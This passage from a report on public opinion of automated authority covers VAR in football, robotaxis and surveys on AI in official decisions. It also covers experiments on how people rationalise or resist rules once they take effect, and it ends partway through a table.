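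Supporters who go to matches are much more hostile. In 2021 the Football Supporters' Association, which represents fans in England and Wales, surveyed 33,243 of them, and 26% supported VAR, according to the Cyprus Mail (2021). When the association asked almost 8,000 fans in 2026, 75.7% answered "no", according to Advanced Television's *Survey* (2026), so at most about 24% supported it. Fans chose whether to respond, and just over half of the 2026 group attend more than 15 home games a season. The association also asked for a yes or a no, which left no obvious answer for fans who would keep VAR with changes, the most popular option in YouGov's surveys.

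Viewers rate VAR more highly on measurement than on judgement. In YouGov's 2026 survey, 80% said it was effective in confirming whether the ball had crossed the goal line, and 58% said it did well on offside. But 58% said it had worked badly on penalties, and 52% said the same of straight red cards.

The distinction between measurement and judgement does not fully explain fans' views. According to Gaydio, the supporters' association found that a slight majority favoured using VAR to review red cards, which takes judgement, while fans still opposed using it for offside, which is mostly measurement. An offside check can cancel a goal while people are still celebrating, whereas a red-card check interrupts much less. Goal-line technology is both factual and nearly instant, and 93% of the same fans supported it. Speed may matter to people in the stadium as much as accuracy does. A slight majority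 also backed a challenge system that, like baseball's, would limit the number of interventions.

### Sweden refused and Norway regretted

Swedish clubs looked at how VAR was used elsewhere and rejected it. Members must hold a majority in each club, so supporters can pass motions that bind the club. Inside World Football's *Swedish clubs reject introduction of VAR into top-tier league* (2024) reports that the president of the Swedish football association had favoured VAR but gave way after 18 elite clubs said they opposed it. The top division was still playing without VAR in July 2026, although FotbollDirekt's *Kritisk till domarbasens VAR-önskan* quotes the head of referees as willing to try it if everyone agreed.

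Supporters knew that rejecting VAR meant accepting some wrong calls. In each of two seasons, the league's referees logged 41 incidents in which VAR would have intervened, or about one for every six matches. Svante Samuelsson, an official of the Swedish leagues, told the Associated Press that watching the Premier League had strongly influenced fans, and summed up their reasoning as "It's better for it to be wrong than to have to wait." Swedes had seen VAR on television but not in their own league, so their refusal could partly reflect status quo bias.

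Norway is a better test because its top division introduced VAR in 2023, before the clubs had agreed on a position. One offside check took seven minutes. Fans threw fish cakes and tennis balls onto the pitch, and officials abandoned a match, according to Flashscore's *Norwegian clubs decide not to scrap VAR after all following heated debate*. The chairman of the Norwegian supporters' alliance said opposition had grown a lot once people saw VAR in full effect.

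In January 2025 the 32 clubs in Norway's top two divisions voted 19 to 13 to scrap video assistant referees (VAR). According to Josimar's *The house of Lise* (2025), the clubs that had played with VAR voted 13 to 6 against it, which means the others voted 7 to 6 to keep it. Clubs with direct experience of VAR were thus more opposed to it, though the numbers are small and bigger clubs have better-organised supporters, which may explain some of the difference. The national federation's congress then kept VAR by 321 votes to 129. Grassroots clubs that do not use it decided the outcome, according to Inside World Football's *Norwegian FA members vote to keep VAR*.

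Norwegian supporters had not chosen VAR and could not challenge its decisions, and they could see the delays it caused. After two seasons VAR was the status quo, yet many of the people who knew it best wanted to go back to refereeing without it. Status quo bias and habituation can't easily explain this, unless two seasons were too short for either to take effect.

### Fear of driverless cars

Driverless cars make driving decisions but do not make rulings about people, such as issuing a fine or refusing a benefit, so public opinion of them is only indirect evidence about automated authority. That opinion does show how people respond when they share a street with a machine whose mistakes can injure them.

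For about a decade, the American Automobile Association (AAA), a federation of motoring clubs, has asked drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle.

| Survey | Afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2016 | 75% |
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018 | 73% |
| Early 2019 | 71% |
| 2021 | 54% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

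The rise in early 2018 followed the first death of a pedestrian in a crash with a self-driving car. That March, an Uber test vehicle struck Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Korosec (2018), in *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*, linked the ten-point rise to that crash and other recent incidents. The crash is a likely cause, but the December figure was unusually low, so part of the rise may be a return to the usual level. Fear was almost as high a year later, so any effect of the crash lasted more than a few months.

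Hardly any of these drivers had ridden in a driverless car. They were reacting to news, which can shift opinion in either direction even among people who have never used the technology. The 13-point jump in 2023 came when driverless taxis operated in only a few cities.

In 2019, AAA's expert said that hands-on exposure in controlled, low-risk settings would play a key part in easing fears of self-driving cars (Insurance Journal, 2019). In AAA's survey that year, 71% were afraid to ride in one, and 55% believed that most cars would be able to drive themselves by 2029. At least a quarter must have held both views, so rationalisation had evidently not reassured them.

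Fear of self-driving cars has fallen since 2023, but few people trust them. In 2025, 13% of drivers said they would trust a self-driving vehicle, up from 9% a year earlier, and 26% were unsure, according to KQAK's *AAA*. Most people in the country surveyed still have no robotaxi to try.

### San Francisco before and after robotaxis spread

The robotaxi company Waymo began commercial service in San Francisco in 2023 and opened to the general public in 2024. By June 2025 it had 27% of the city's ride-hailing market, according to The Star's *Waymo leads autonomous taxi race in the US* (2025). GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) reports voters' answers to the same question before and after most of that growth.

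| Allow driverless cars to carry passengers in the city | September 2023 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 19% | 38% |
| Somewhat support | 25% | 29% |
| Somewhat oppose | 16% | 13% |
| Strongly oppose | 35% | 16% |

Total support for driverless cars rose from 44% to 67%, far more than sampling error could produce. GrowSF, a local advocacy group, concluded that the cars' real-world performance had won over the most vocal critics. That may be right, but the two polls questioned different people, and there was no comparison city. National fear fell by only seven points in AAA's surveys over roughly the same period, which suggests a local effect. However, AAA asked about riding in a driverless car, while GrowSF asked about allowing them on the road.

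The company running most of the cars had also changed. Waymo's main rival in 2023 was Cruise, which had a series of incidents. In October 2023, a month after the first poll, a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permit, and its owner, General Motors, abandoned the robotaxi business in 2024. By 2025 San Franciscans were mostly judging Waymo, the operator that had survived, which creates a bias like the one in the American surveys of red-light cameras. Still, support for driverless cars rose despite a serious and widely reported injury, perhaps because people could blame one company and see it removed.

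Supporters of driverless cars mostly gave reasons they could have learned from experience. In open-ended answers, 30% said the cars were safer than human drivers, 18% said they were dependable or efficient, and 16% said they were safer than ride-shares. Another 12% called them the way of the future, which sounds closer to accepting them as inevitable.

Visible failures since then do not seem to have reversed the trend. In December 2025 a power cut stranded hundreds of Waymo cars at junctions, and in 2026 the company recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles after one drove into floodwater in Texas. A San Francisco Chronicle poll taken after both events, which Mass Transit republished, found that 42% of 1,077 registered voters considered self-driving cars a good thing, 18% were negative and 39% had mixed feelings. The favourable share was 67% in the earlier GrowSF poll, but that poll did not offer "mixed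 feelings" as an answer, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Among people who took a side, 70% were favourable in both polls.

People choose whether to ride in a driverless car, and those who dislike their first trip need not take another. Pedestrians and cyclists cannot avoid the cars so easily, and surveys rarely examine them separately. Bike Pittsburgh, a cycling organisation, surveyed residents in 2017, when companies were testing self-driving cars in the city with a safety driver on board. Those who had encountered one while walking or cycling expected greater safety benefits than those who had not. The survey is old, and people who answer a cycling group's questionnaire are not typical of the city, so it is only weak evidence that people who encounter the cars without choosing to can also view them favourably.

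Denver may provide a clearer test. Axios' *Poll* (2026) found likely voters there reluctant to ride with Waymo in August 2026, when one in ten had already done so. That month one of the cars was stuck in roadworks for about an hour. If pollsters return once the service is common, they could separate people who ride from people who only encounter the cars on the street. When a car blocks a bus or stops in a cycle lane, the second group can only complain to the company or its regulators afterwards.

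## Opinion on AI in official decisions since 2022

Unlike a robotaxi, the software that scores a loan application or a benefit claim is out of most people's sight, so researchers mostly have to describe such decisions to people and ask what they think. Researchers who have repeated their questions since 2022 have usually found opinion becoming less favourable, even as chatbots made AI part of daily life.

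### Switzerland before and after ChatGPT

The Swiss study is the best evidence of this decline, because Baumann and colleagues asked about particular decisions and used the same wording both times. Their two surveys, in early 2022 and mid-2023, fell on either side of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Each time, respondents read that AI is software that learns from data and then makes decisions or predictions. The explanation gave examples such as Alexa and self-driving cars, and told people to leave film robots out of their answers. They then considered seven decisions:

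- identifying fake news on a social network
- setting an insurance premium from someone's claims history
- granting a loan on the basis of credit history
- making a diagnosis from a patient's medical data
- choosing whom to interview for a job from their CVs
- ending a patient's therapy
- releasing a prisoner

For each decision, respondents rated how acceptable it would be "if this decision was made by an AI system". Only the release of a prisoner is plainly a decision for the state, though several of the others can affect people just as seriously.

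The paper's main chart shows that acceptance fell by more than chance would explain in four of the seven, although the number given in its text is five. Averaged across all seven, the share answering "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%, while the share answering "definitely acceptable" fell from 13% to 10%. The share choosing the milder "rather unacceptable" hardly changed, so total opposition grew by about five points, to 52%, and became more intense.

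The researchers also asked who should make each decision.

| Best way to decide (average of the seven decisions) | Early 2022 | Mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 8% | 7% |
| AI, with a person checking and stepping in if necessary | 30% | 26% |
| A person, with advice from AI | 42% | 41% |
| A person alone | 18% | 26% |
| Don't know | 2% | 1% |

Two-thirds of the Swiss still wanted people and AI to share the work in 2023. Support fell most for having AI decide and a person check, an arrangement that resembles the second stage of Utah's prescription pilot. Support for AI deciding alone could not fall much because hardly anyone had wanted it before.

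Acceptance fell more in some groups than in others. The table shows average acceptance of AI for medical diagnosis on a scale from 1 ("not acceptable at all") to 5 ("definitely acceptable").

| Group | Early 2022 | Mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| General education only | 2.68 | 2.40 |
| University degree | 2.97 | 2.92 |
| French speakers | 2.75 | 2.33 |
| German speakers | 2.76 | 2.63 |
| Women | 2.57 | 2.32 |
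| Men | 2.94 | 2.80 |

Baumann and colleagues conclude that existing divisions widened. Judging by the standard errors in their paper, though, chance could easily explain the wider gap between men and women on diagnosis and the wider gap between education groups. The evidence for a wider gap between language groups is stronger, at least on who should decide. The share who wanted only a person to decide on ending therapy rose from 30% to 56% among French speakers and from 28% to 32% among German speakers.

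It is much harder to say why opinion changed, especially because each survey questioned different people. By the summer of 2023, 45% of respondents had tried ChatGPT, 52% had only heard or read about it, and fewer than 4% had never heard of it, so there was almost no comparison group of people unaware of it. Comparing users with non-users would not explain the change either, because users may already have been keener on AI.

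AI was also in the news far more than before, and the researchers think reports of chatbots making things up probably added to the scepticism. The language split gives this slight support, because ChatGPT reached French-speaking and German-speaking Switzerland at the same time but the two regions have different newspapers and broadcasters. However, the regions also differ in other ways, and the researchers did not analyse the content of the coverage.

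### Britain and the OECD countries

In Britain, opinion changed most sharply on software that assesses whether people are eligible for welfare benefits. In surveys by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 44% of respondents were concerned about it in 2022/23 and 59% in late 2024, according to *How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2025). For most uses of AI, people saw about as much benefit as before but worried more.

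The first survey, described in the Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), covered 17 uses of AI, and the second covered eight, six of which were the same. According to NatCen, the research organisation whose panel supplied the second survey's respondents, concern rose for all six except driverless cars. According to a presentation by Modhvadia, in *How do people feel about AI?*, the first survey sampled Great Britain and the second sampled the whole United Kingdom. Northern Ireland has about 3% of the UK's population, far too little to produce a 15-point rise.

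Only 18% of people in the second survey had heard of AI being used to assess benefit claims, so at least 41% were concerned about a use they had not heard of before the survey. Bad personal experience is therefore unlikely to explain most of the rise. General unease about AI and news about other software are more plausible explanations. In January 2024, a television drama brought the Post Office scandal, in which a faulty accounting system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions, to a mass audience. The system was not AI, but viewers saw officials trust a computer over the people they accused.

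By contrast, 90% had heard of police use of facial recognition, and only 39% were concerned about it. Concern was higher among Black respondents (57%) and Asian respondents (52%). Both groups were also more worried about false accusations than the public as a whole, so a national average can understate how strongly people object when they expect the system to make mistakes about them.

The main findings of the British government's tracking survey are about AI in general. *Survey shows mixed public attitudes towards data and AI* (Say) reports that the third wave found people becoming more pessimistic about AI's effect on society. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the fourth wave, *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), in December 2024. It had more than 5,000 respondents and concluded that perceptions were "dominated by concerns", according to *DSIT survey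 on public's attitudes to AI reveals 'fears and concerns'* (Trendall, 2024).

A newer and much larger survey by the same department, DSIT (2026), covers 30,698 adults who responded between November 2025 and March 2026. It has no earlier results for comparison. Seventy-seven per cent were comfortable with government using the data it collects "to make better decisions and deliver services". This wording may have raised the figure because it describes the decisions as better and doesn't mention AI, so the 77% should not be counted as supporters of automated decisions.

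The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, surveys trust in public institutions in its member countries. It added a question about AI in 2025, so there is no trend yet. People rated their confidence that government agencies using AI in future would achieve six outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 10. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) counts a rating of 6 or more as confident.

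| Outcome | Confident, OECD average |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight and final say in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about where and how agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

Thirty-five per cent were not confident about any of the six. These answers are predictions and do not measure acceptance, since someone might doubt that AI will be fair and still prefer it to a six-month wait. In a separate OECD survey from 2024, 40% thought that using AI to help process and approve applications for social programmes was good for users, 25% thought it was not, and 30% were uncertain. That question is more directly about automated authority, although "help process" could mean anything from sorting the post to refusing a claim.

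### Daily tracking in the United States

American surveys are mostly about AI in general. *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) cites a September 2025 Pew Research Center report that most Americans saw a role for AI in daily life but were more concerned than excited about its spread. A more specific poll by PayIt, which sells digital payment systems to governments, found that the share of people uncomfortable with agencies using AI to provide services rose from 45% in 2024 to 50% in 2025, according to Smart Cities Dive. With 850 respondents, a five-point rise is barely more than chance could explain. The question also covers simple services, such as a chatbot that gives a public library's opening hours, so it does not measure opinion on official decisions alone.

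The most detailed record comes from *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026), which describes an automated survey that has recruited 11 American adults every day since April 18, 2024. Jones, a sociologist, paid for the survey himself. Respondents rate their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence", and he converts their answers to a scale from −3 to +3. By May 31, 2026 he had 8,551 answers. Americans on this measure still favoured AI development, but average support fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days to 0.46 in the last 30.

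Jones fitted two straight lines to the daily results and found that support rose by about 0.41 points a year until April 2025, then fell by about 0.98 points a year. On those lines, support would have been back at its April 2024 starting level by about September 2025, so two surveys taken in those months would have found no change. The Swiss study had only two waves, so it could have missed a similar rise or fall between them.

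Jones's respondents are paid online survey-takers, not a random sample of the country. More importantly, their reasons for supporting or opposing AI often have little to do with AI making decisions about people. In written comments, the odds that someone mentioned water or electricity rose more than sixfold each year. Republicans were more supportive than Democrats from December 2024, a month after winning the presidency and Congress. Someone who turns against AI because of a data centre's water use may not have changed their mind about whether software should assess a tax return, and surveys that ask only about "AI" cannot separate the two opinions.

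### Familiarity and approval

People who know or use AI more tend to think better of it. In the OECD survey, about three in ten of those who said they could explain AI to someone else were confident about five or six of the outcomes, compared with about two in ten of those with only a general idea of what AI is and one in ten of those unfamiliar with it.

Eriksson and colleagues examined this in more detail with 589 Americans and a list of 100 ways to use or treat AI, from thanking an assistant to letting AI determine criminal sentences. Each person rated 12 of them. People with more experience of AI in general tended to find the uses more acceptable, with a correlation of 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People with more experience of a particular use also tended to find that use more acceptable, with a typical correlation of 0.34 for personal uses and 0.21 for uses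 by organisations.

However, people may use AI because they already like it. Suppose 50 people in a group of 100 like AI, 50 do not, and nobody changes their mind. If 40 of those who like AI use it, and 10 of those who dislike it do, then 80% of users and 20% of non-users will like AI. A survey would find this 60-point gap even though using AI had changed nobody's opinion.

The results for organisations are a partial answer to this objection, because people seldom choose whether a company or government office uses AI on them. The correlation was weaker there, as expected if choice explains part of it, but it did not disappear. But the researchers relied on people to report their own experience. Someone who likes AI may be quicker to notice it or more willing to report it, and someone whom a screening program rejected for a job may not know that one was used.

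Eriksson and colleagues suggest a feedback loop, in which people use the more acceptable kinds of AI more often, and using them increases acceptance further. Their data fit this idea, but would fit equally well if use had no effect on acceptance. The Swiss results are hard to reconcile with such an effect, because nearly half the population had tried ChatGPT by mid-2023, yet average acceptance of AI in decisions had fallen. Use may still have made people more accepting than they would otherwise have been, but if bad news outweighed this effect, it was too weak to determine the trend.

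People more familiar with AI can also be more wary of it. *Public perceptions of AI-driven decision-making in healthcare* (Westerbeek, de León and van Weert, 2026) analysed how far 3,915 people in the Netherlands agreed that more automated decision-making in healthcare would be helpful, risky and fairer. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 4.8 for risky, 3.5 for helpful and 3.1 for fairer. People more familiar with AI gave higher ratings on all three, after allowing for age, sex, education and other factors, but the effects were small. A person one standard deviation above the average in familiarity rated automated decisions about 0.3 points more helpful, and only about 0.1 points each riskier and fairer.

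This is less contradictory than it sounds, because the researchers measured familiarity with generative AI, ChatGPT, deepfakes, algorithms and chatbots. Knowing what a deepfake is gives someone a good reason to be careful. While greater familiarity went with seeing more risk, respondents who used chatbots more often for health questions saw less risk in automated decisions. Very few respondents often used chatbots this way, and people who find AI risky presumably avoid asking it about their symptoms.

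The Dutch data come from the first of six planned waves of a panel survey. Later waves should show whether people become more favourable to automated decisions after they start using chatbots or were more favourable already.

### Routine tasks, difficult judgements and national differences

Support also depends on how complex the task is. *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) reports a November 2024 survey that asked people in Britain and Japan about "AI performing simple routine tasks in public administration" and then about AI performing complex ones. On a scale from 1 (no support) to 5 (complete support), British respondents averaged 2.72 for simple tasks and 2.23 for complex ones. Japanese respondents averaged 3.08 and 2.75.

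The researchers describe both publics as relatively open to AI in routine work. That seems generous for Britain, where the average is below the midpoint of the scale even for simple tasks. Part of the difference between the countries may come from how people use rating scales, because Japanese answers were less spread out. Within each country, the belief that AI has many beneficial applications was the strongest predictor of support, and people who trusted the government were also more supportive.

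The questions did not define "simple" or "complex", so one respondent may have pictured data entry and another a parking fine. Fines for parking or for speeding caught on camera are routine to issue, but they are still binding.

An older survey asked people about specific cases and found a less consistent pattern. *Automation scenarios* (2024) reports answers from 1,500 people in Estonia, 2,001 in Germany and 1,000 in Sweden, collected in October and November 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. In one scenario, software scores unemployed people on a 20-item questionnaire and assigns them to different kinds of training and support. In another, it estimates a child's risk of harm at home, and a high score triggers steps such as a visit from social workers. The table shows attitudes on a scale from 1 to 4, where higher numbers are more favourable.

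| | Sorting job seekers | Scoring risk to children |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 2.27 | 2.85 |
| Germany | 2.47 | 2.79 |
| Sweden | 2.35 | 2.90 |

In all three countries, people were more favourable to the child-welfare system, although it involves a harder and more sensitive judgement. Respondents rated different statements in each scenario, so the two columns are only roughly comparable. People may prefer the child-welfare system because a social worker who visits the family can find that the software was wrong, whereas the job seeker's score directly decides what help they get. They may also think that missing a child in danger is worse than an unnecessary visit.

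The differences between countries were small, and their direction depended on the system. Germans were the most favourable to sorting job seekers and the least favourable to scoring risk to children. The results also do not suggest that people in more digital countries simply get used to automation. The researchers describe Estonia and Sweden as more digitalised than Germany, yet Estonians liked the job-seeker system least. Estonia was again among the sceptical countries in the OECD's 2025 survey, with more than 40% of people confident in none of the six outcomes.

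Britain was in the same sceptical group, while an unusually large share of Swiss people had positive expectations. Swiss opinion could therefore have become less favourable since 2022 and still be favourable compared with other countries, though the two surveys asked about different things.

### Why AI may not follow the cameras

Britons came to view speed cameras more favourably between the mid-2000s and 2017. Opinion of AI in official decisions could still improve in the same way. The OECD thinks it might as government use becomes more common, but says greater awareness could instead make people more conscious of the risks. There are several reasons not to expect the same improvement for AI.

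The systems called "AI" keep changing, whereas British drivers in 2017 were judging much the same speed camera as in 2005. The Swiss respondents of 2022 read about Alexa and Amazon's recommendations, and those of 2023 read the same words after months of news about a program that could write essays. By 2026 an AI was issuing prescriptions in Utah. A person can get used to one system and then find that an agency has replaced it with another that makes more of the decision itself. Familiarity with the old system may then count for little, because the new one gives people something else to assess and possibly object to.

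Much of the exposure is also to a different kind of AI. In DSIT's survey, 59% of British adults had used generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, in the previous three months. They most often chose easier access to information or advice as a benefit of AI (47%), and 74% worried that the information might be inaccurate. These are the hopes and worries of people who ask a chatbot questions. They can ignore a bad answer or ask again, whereas a claimant whose benefit has stopped must appeal while the rent is due. Liking a chatbot may make someone feel better about AI in general, but they learn little from it about being under an AI's authority.

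Finally, people often do not know that software has judged them. A driver caught by a camera gets a notice saying so, but a rejected loan applicant may be told only of the rejection. British lenders have used automated credit scoring for decades, and it has presumably been applied to most people with a mortgage. Yet only 24% of respondents in the Ada Lovelace Institute survey had heard of AI that assesses how likely someone is to repay a loan. Some of the others probably knew about credit scores but did not think of them as AI.

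Surveys that ask people whether they have experienced an automated decision will count those who never found out about one as having no experience. The group with experience will contain mainly people who noticed, perhaps because a website told them or because something went wrong. Comparing the two groups therefore gives little evidence of how exposure affects opinion.

It also affects how people first form an opinion. Most drivers can see from experience that they usually pass a speed camera without getting a ticket, but many people first heard about Robodebt and the Dutch fraud model because of the harm they caused.

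## Experiments on accepting rules once they are in force

When a new system is introduced, its performance, the news about it and people's experience of it usually change together, so it is hard to tell from surveys which of them changed opinion. Experiments can hold some of these constant. Psychologists and economists have run experiments on speed limits, smoking bans and taxes, and found that people sometimes became more supportive of a rule before it could have benefited them, and sometimes turned against a rule because it was likely to take effect. No machine enforced any of these rules, so the results concern restrictions in general rather than automation.

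### Four ways to like a rule that works no better

Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more after meeting them repeatedly. In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc showed people nonsense words up to 25 times each, and they guessed more favourable meanings for the words they had seen more often. If cameras had the same effect, opinion should improve gradually, especially among the people who pass them most often. The evidence from roads does not fit this well. Gothenburg car owners who paid the road charge more often liked it less, and New Zealand's truck drivers lost faith in speed cameras faster than the public did. Unlike the people in Zajonc's experiment, drivers who are charged or fined have a new reason to be annoyed each time they pay.

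Existence bias is the tendency to treat something's existence as a sign that it is good. It is one possible source of status quo bias, along with the extra weight that people give to losses. It does not require repeated contact with a rule, so opinion can change as soon as someone learns that the rule is in place, even if it does not affect them. In *COVID-19 Vaccine Passport and International Traveling*, an American experiment from 2021, respondents who saw a vaccine passport presented as the status quo rated it as more important than other respondents did, and as less unfair on four of five measures. But they were no more likely to think that it would increase vaccination, and their views on how easily people could forge it were no different.

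This kind of preference may fade if people decide repeatedly. In *Can Decision Biases Improve Insurance Outcomes?*, participants chose over several rounds what share of a loss to bear themselves. At first, those whose starting policy gave full cover chose to bear less than those whose starting policy shared the cost. The gap was under six percentage points by the second round and about one by the fourth. Citizens have far fewer chances to reconsider a road charge, so the bias may last much longer outside the laboratory.

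Rationalisation means finding merits in an arrangement because it can't be avoided. A driver facing a lower speed limit, for example, has a motive to decide that driving fast was never very important. If people rationalise, opinion of a rule should improve when it becomes unavoidable, mostly among the people it restricts, and they should value the freedom they have lost less.

System justification is a similar motive directed at a whole social order. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* (Kim, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a motivation to see the existing system as fair, good and inevitable, even among people it disadvantages. *Mortality Salience, System Justification, and Candidate Evaluations* reports that the theory also predicts people will defend the system more strongly when it is threatened. If this applied to software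 that assesses benefit claims, claimants who depend on the agency might defend its decisions, and more strongly after a scandal.

### The first days of a new rule

Kristin Laurin, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, reasoned that people feel most stuck with a change on the day it takes effect. In three field studies reported in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), she questioned people shortly before and after a change took effect.

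The first study concerned San Francisco's 2014 ban on selling plastic water bottles. Laurin recruited residents through Facebook advertisements and surveyed them on the Tuesdays before and after the ban took effect, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*. Those surveyed afterwards found the ban less inconvenient and less of an infringement of people's rights than those surveyed before. The two groups were made up of different people, and Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* gives their sizes as 29 before and 50 after. With groups that small, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 23 percentage points on a yes-or-no question.

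The second study followed 248 smokers through Ontario's 2015 ban on smoking in public parks and on the patios of bars and restaurants. They had already reported how often they smoked in those places. Laurin asked them again about that earlier smoking, 127 of them two days before the ban and 121 two days after it. Those asked before the ban gave answers that matched their original reports, but those asked after it gave lower figures than they had originally, as though the ban had restricted them less.

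In the third study, 621 Americans rated Donald Trump in early December 2016, in mid-January, and in the three days after his inauguration. Among those whose attitudes changed after the inauguration, nearly twice as many became more positive about him as became more negative. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*, the shift appeared whether or not people said they had recently learned something that changed their opinion, and also among those who had been negative about his presidency.

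The short gap between surveys helps to separate rationalisation from learning. Suppose support for a speed camera rises from 40% the day before it starts operating to 48% two days later. Nobody yet knows whether it has prevented a crash, and few drivers have passed it often enough to get used to it. If the same rise took a year, either rationalisation or learning could explain it. Even over two days, relief could still contribute to the rise, since a driver who expected chaos could see on the first morning that there was none.

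The smoking study deals with that problem best, because people do not learn from a ban how often they used to smoke on a patio. But once the ban was in force, some smokers may have become reluctant to admit that they had smoked there, even though it was legal at the time. The Trump study's check against learning relied on people knowing what had changed their minds. Such self-reports deserve some caution, since Stockholm's drivers did not notice most of the trips they had given up. Unlike a speed limit, an inauguration also brings a ceremony and a burst of television coverage.

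The Association for Psychological Science predicted from these studies that New York's drivers would view a congestion charge at least slightly more favorably "regardless of how it impacts their commute in practice". Laurin's surveys ended within about a week of each change, so they cannot show that this effect would last through months of bad commutes. Its article also reports that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court's *Roe v. Wade* ruling, but that opinion shifted less after the ruling on same-sex marriage.

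### When people resist

People can also respond to a restriction by valuing the restricted freedom more, which psychologists call reactance. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) tested whether the response depends on how certain the restriction is.

In their first experiment, 76 students read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. A control group read nothing else. A second group also read that the lower limits would definitely take effect, and a third read that they would take effect if a majority of officials voted for them, which was likely. The students then rated how much they would support the lower limits and how much the limits would annoy them. Compared with the control group, students told the limits were certain were more favourable and those told they were likely were less so, though the second difference narrowly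 missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both effects appeared only among students who drove often.

Students might have inferred that a limit nobody was fighting must be a good one. A second experiment tested this explanation with 258 Americans, some of whom read about a ban on using a phone while driving in the United States and others about the same ban in India. If people were only drawing inferences, the country should have made little difference. But when the ban was certain to take effect, those who read about the US ban attached less importance to using a phone while driving than those who read about the Indian one. When the US ban was only likely, they attached more importance to it. A "quite small" chance of the ban failing provoked about as much resistance as a "reasonable" chance.

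Both experiments were small, with about 25 people in each condition of the first and 32 in the second, and small experiments often exaggerate effects. But the results fit the theory closely, because the same rule produced opposite responses only when it affected the person reading about it.

Laurin and colleagues define an absolute restriction as complete, certain and permanent. A restriction is not absolute if it exempts some people, still needs approval, is hard to enforce or might be repealed. They expect people to rationalise a rule that is certain, lasting and hard to escape, and to show reactance otherwise. Their experiments varied only certainty, so the effects of the other two conditions are still predictions. They also accept that some restrictions may be too sudden or abhorrent to rationalise, and that people's beliefs about a rule may matter more than its actual terms.

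Norwegian football fits the prediction. Supporters could hope to vote out video refereeing through their clubs, and their opposition hardened after it was introduced, although the delays it caused would also explain that. Stockholm's congestion charge is harder to explain with the theory. It began as a trial with a fixed end and a referendum to follow, so it was neither permanent nor certain to survive. Reactance should therefore have held support down, but support rose soon after the launch.

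Resistance to a rule can also spread to other behavior. Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues (2021, *Vaccination policy reactance*) found in German and American surveys and experiments during the pandemic that mandatory Covid vaccination could reduce people's intention to get a flu vaccine and to take other precautions. A survey limited to the disputed rule would miss this effect.

### Anger before and after

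*Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation* (Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm, 2025) reports the largest recent set of studies. It begins with a survey of 49,674 people in 26 European countries, conducted in two rounds in 2005 and 2006. Belgium, Scotland and Spain introduced workplace smoking bans between the rounds. Average opposition, measured on a four-point scale, fell by 17% in Scotland and 6% in Belgium but did not fall significantly in Spain, according to Faunalytics' *Getting Past The Growing Pains Of Systemic Policy Change*. The researchers suggest that people in Spain kept arguing about the ban because it was partial and more permissive. That matches the theory about absolute restrictions, but the researchers offered this explanation after seeing the result, and one country cannot confirm it.

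They then ran six experiments with 4,629 people in Britain and Germany. Participants read about a policy, such as a meat tax, a vaccine mandate or a motorway speed limit, that would start in a year or had started a year earlier. Those who read about the existing policy reported less anger at the government, whatever their general view of vaccines or speed limits. Across the experiments, resistance was 16% lower for existing policies than for planned ones.

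Nobody in these experiments lived under the policy, so neither habituation nor personal experience can explain the difference. Granulo and colleagues attribute much of it to attention. They argue that people think about their own losses before a change and more about society's gains afterwards. Consistent with this, participants who first wrote about their own losses from a ban on commuting by car resisted it more, while those who read about its benefits to society resisted it less. But some participants may have been calmer because they reasoned that a policy still in force after a year had caused no disaster big enough to end it.

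The Technical University of Munich's *Why people reject new rules* (2025) quotes Granulo as saying that resistance is "less robust than many politicians fear". His experiments mostly measured anger and frustration, which can fade without turning into support. Much of the opposition to Stockholm's road charge faded this way in 2007. Researchers still disagree about when opposition becomes strong enough to reverse a policy. *Reactions to policy action*, a review of backlash to climate measures, describes the conditions for backlash as unclear.

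### What a trial run can teach

Support can also rise after a launch simply because people had expected something worse. Economists can test this in a laboratory market, where they know exactly how a policy affects each participant's earnings. In *The Acceptability of Efficiency-enhancing Environmental Taxes, Subsidies and Regulation*, Cherry, Kallbekken and Kroll had participants vote on taxes, subsidies and quantity limits that would have raised the group's total earnings. More than half of voters opposed them. Voters disliked the subsidies and limits as well as the taxes, so they were not merely reacting to the word "tax". In a later experiment by the same economists, participants voted again after a trial period under a tax, and the trial reduced opposition.

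A simplified market shows how this can happen. Suppose five people can each buy up to two units of a good. The first unit is worth 10 to its buyer and the second 4, but every unit bought costs each of the other four people 1.5. Without a tax, everyone buys two. A tax of 6 per unit makes the second unit not worth buying, and the organisers divide the revenue equally among the five participants. A participant who forgets the refund and assumes that the others will keep buying two units expects to lose heavily from the tax.

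| One participant's result | No tax | Tax of 6, as feared | Tax of 6, in practice | Tax of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
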